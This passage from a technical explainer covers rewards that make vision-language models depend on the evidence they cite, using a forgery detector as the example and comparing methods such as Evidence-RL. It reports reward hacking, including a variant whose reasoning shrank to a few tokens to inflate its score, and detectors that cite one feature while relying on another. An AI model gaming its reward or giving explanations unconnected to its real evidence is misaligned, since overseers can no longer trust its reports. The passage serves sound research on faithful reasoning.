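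### How a dependence reward can go wrong

A reward that measures dependence correctly may still reward dependence on the wrong thing. Hiding the box around the politician's mouth also hides everything else in the box. If the detector relies on a microphone that overlaps the chin, hiding the box will lower its probability of "fake", and it will receive the reward even though its explanation cites the lip. Control regions elsewhere in the image do not solve this problem. The developer has to change one property inside the box, such as the sharpness of the lip, and leave the microphone unchanged.

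The reward can also reinforce reactions to the mask itself. To avoid the weaknesses of blur and coloured patches, *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses an image generator to fill the region with plausible content. This is reasonable for most questions but would be a bad choice for forgery detection, because a generated mouth in a genuine photograph is itself a forgery. The blended training images of Jiang and colleagues allow a better replacement, because the developer still has the genuine photograph and can restore the original mouth.

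Control regions reduce the problem but may not remove it. Random boxes often fall on the background, and hiding background matters less than hiding an object. *Evidence-RL* checked for this by using a random object's box as the evidence region. The average margin fell from 0.27 to 0.02, so the method does not simply reward reactions to hidden objects.

Choosing the region is also difficult, because the regions people mark may not be the ones that affect a model. Jojic and colleagues therefore select regions where changes affect the answers of two large models, and they found such regions for 2,019 of 5,000 questions. This is a cheap way to label images, but if both models use the bookshelf as a shortcut, a reward based on their labels would teach the detector to use it too.

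None of these methods hides the region that the model cites and rewards the resulting change in its answer. *Evidence-RL* hides an object specified in the dataset, so a detector could depend on the mouth, write about the ear and still earn the full reward. Hiding the box that the model draws would connect the reward to the explanation, but the detector could then draw a box around the whole photograph, since hiding everything would almost certainly change the verdict. Preventing this would require the size penalty that Liu and colleagues used to stop crops from growing.

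A dependence reward may also discourage a model from using redundant evidence. A detector that uses both a blurred lip and a mismatched shadow would receive a lower reward than one that ignores the shadow, even though using both would make it more reliable on photographs that contain only one of these flaws.

The clearest case of reward hacking is a variant of *Evidence-RL* that averaged the evidence margin over the whole chain-of-thought. The model raised its average by leaving out words with low margins. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the margin applied only to the final answer. When asked how many beds were in an image, it wrote only "The beds/2". This variant earned a higher reward during training, so choosing by evidence margin would have favored it despite its worse explanations. Its accuracy on the nine benchmarks rose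 by 10.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the final-answer version.

### Retesting with a different intervention

A developer should therefore test the finished model with an intervention that the training did not use. If the model has learned to depend on the evidence, its answers should also respond to other changes in that evidence, which may not happen if it has only learned to react to a grey patch or a missing half of its reasoning.

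| Source | What the reward tests | Main tests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a judge can answer from the crops | Wrong crops, noise and partial masks; judge and human ratings |
| Hou and colleagues | Whether a judge finds the crops useful | Accuracy; whether a judge finds the target in the crops |
| *Evidence-RL* | Effect of hiding an object compared with control regions | Accuracy, including on images that contradict expectations |
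| *Faithful-MR1* | Attention at tokens that change when the evidence is masked | Accuracy; a judge's reading of the reasoning |
| Xu, Jing and colleagues | Answers with the evidence or irrelevant regions masked | Accuracy; agreement with evidence regions that people checked |
| Mendi and Bent | Effect of completing the reasoning | Neutral filler in place of the reasoning |

Liu and colleagues retested their trained models with interventions that were not part of the reward, as did Mendi and Bent. *Evidence-RL* also tried zeros and noise in place of averages, but to choose a training signal, not to compare models before and after training.

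For the forgery detector, a developer could train several copies with the dependence reward and several without it, using different random seeds. If training hid the mouth by averaging its internal representation, the retest could instead restore the genuine mouth in unseen forgeries. The developer would make an equally large edit elsewhere as a control, clean up the bookshelf in a separate test, and record the verdict and new explanation each time. If the rewarded copies react more strongly than the others when the mouth is hidden, but not when it is restored, they have probably learned to react to the hiding itself, and a reader still has no reason to trust what they say about the lip.
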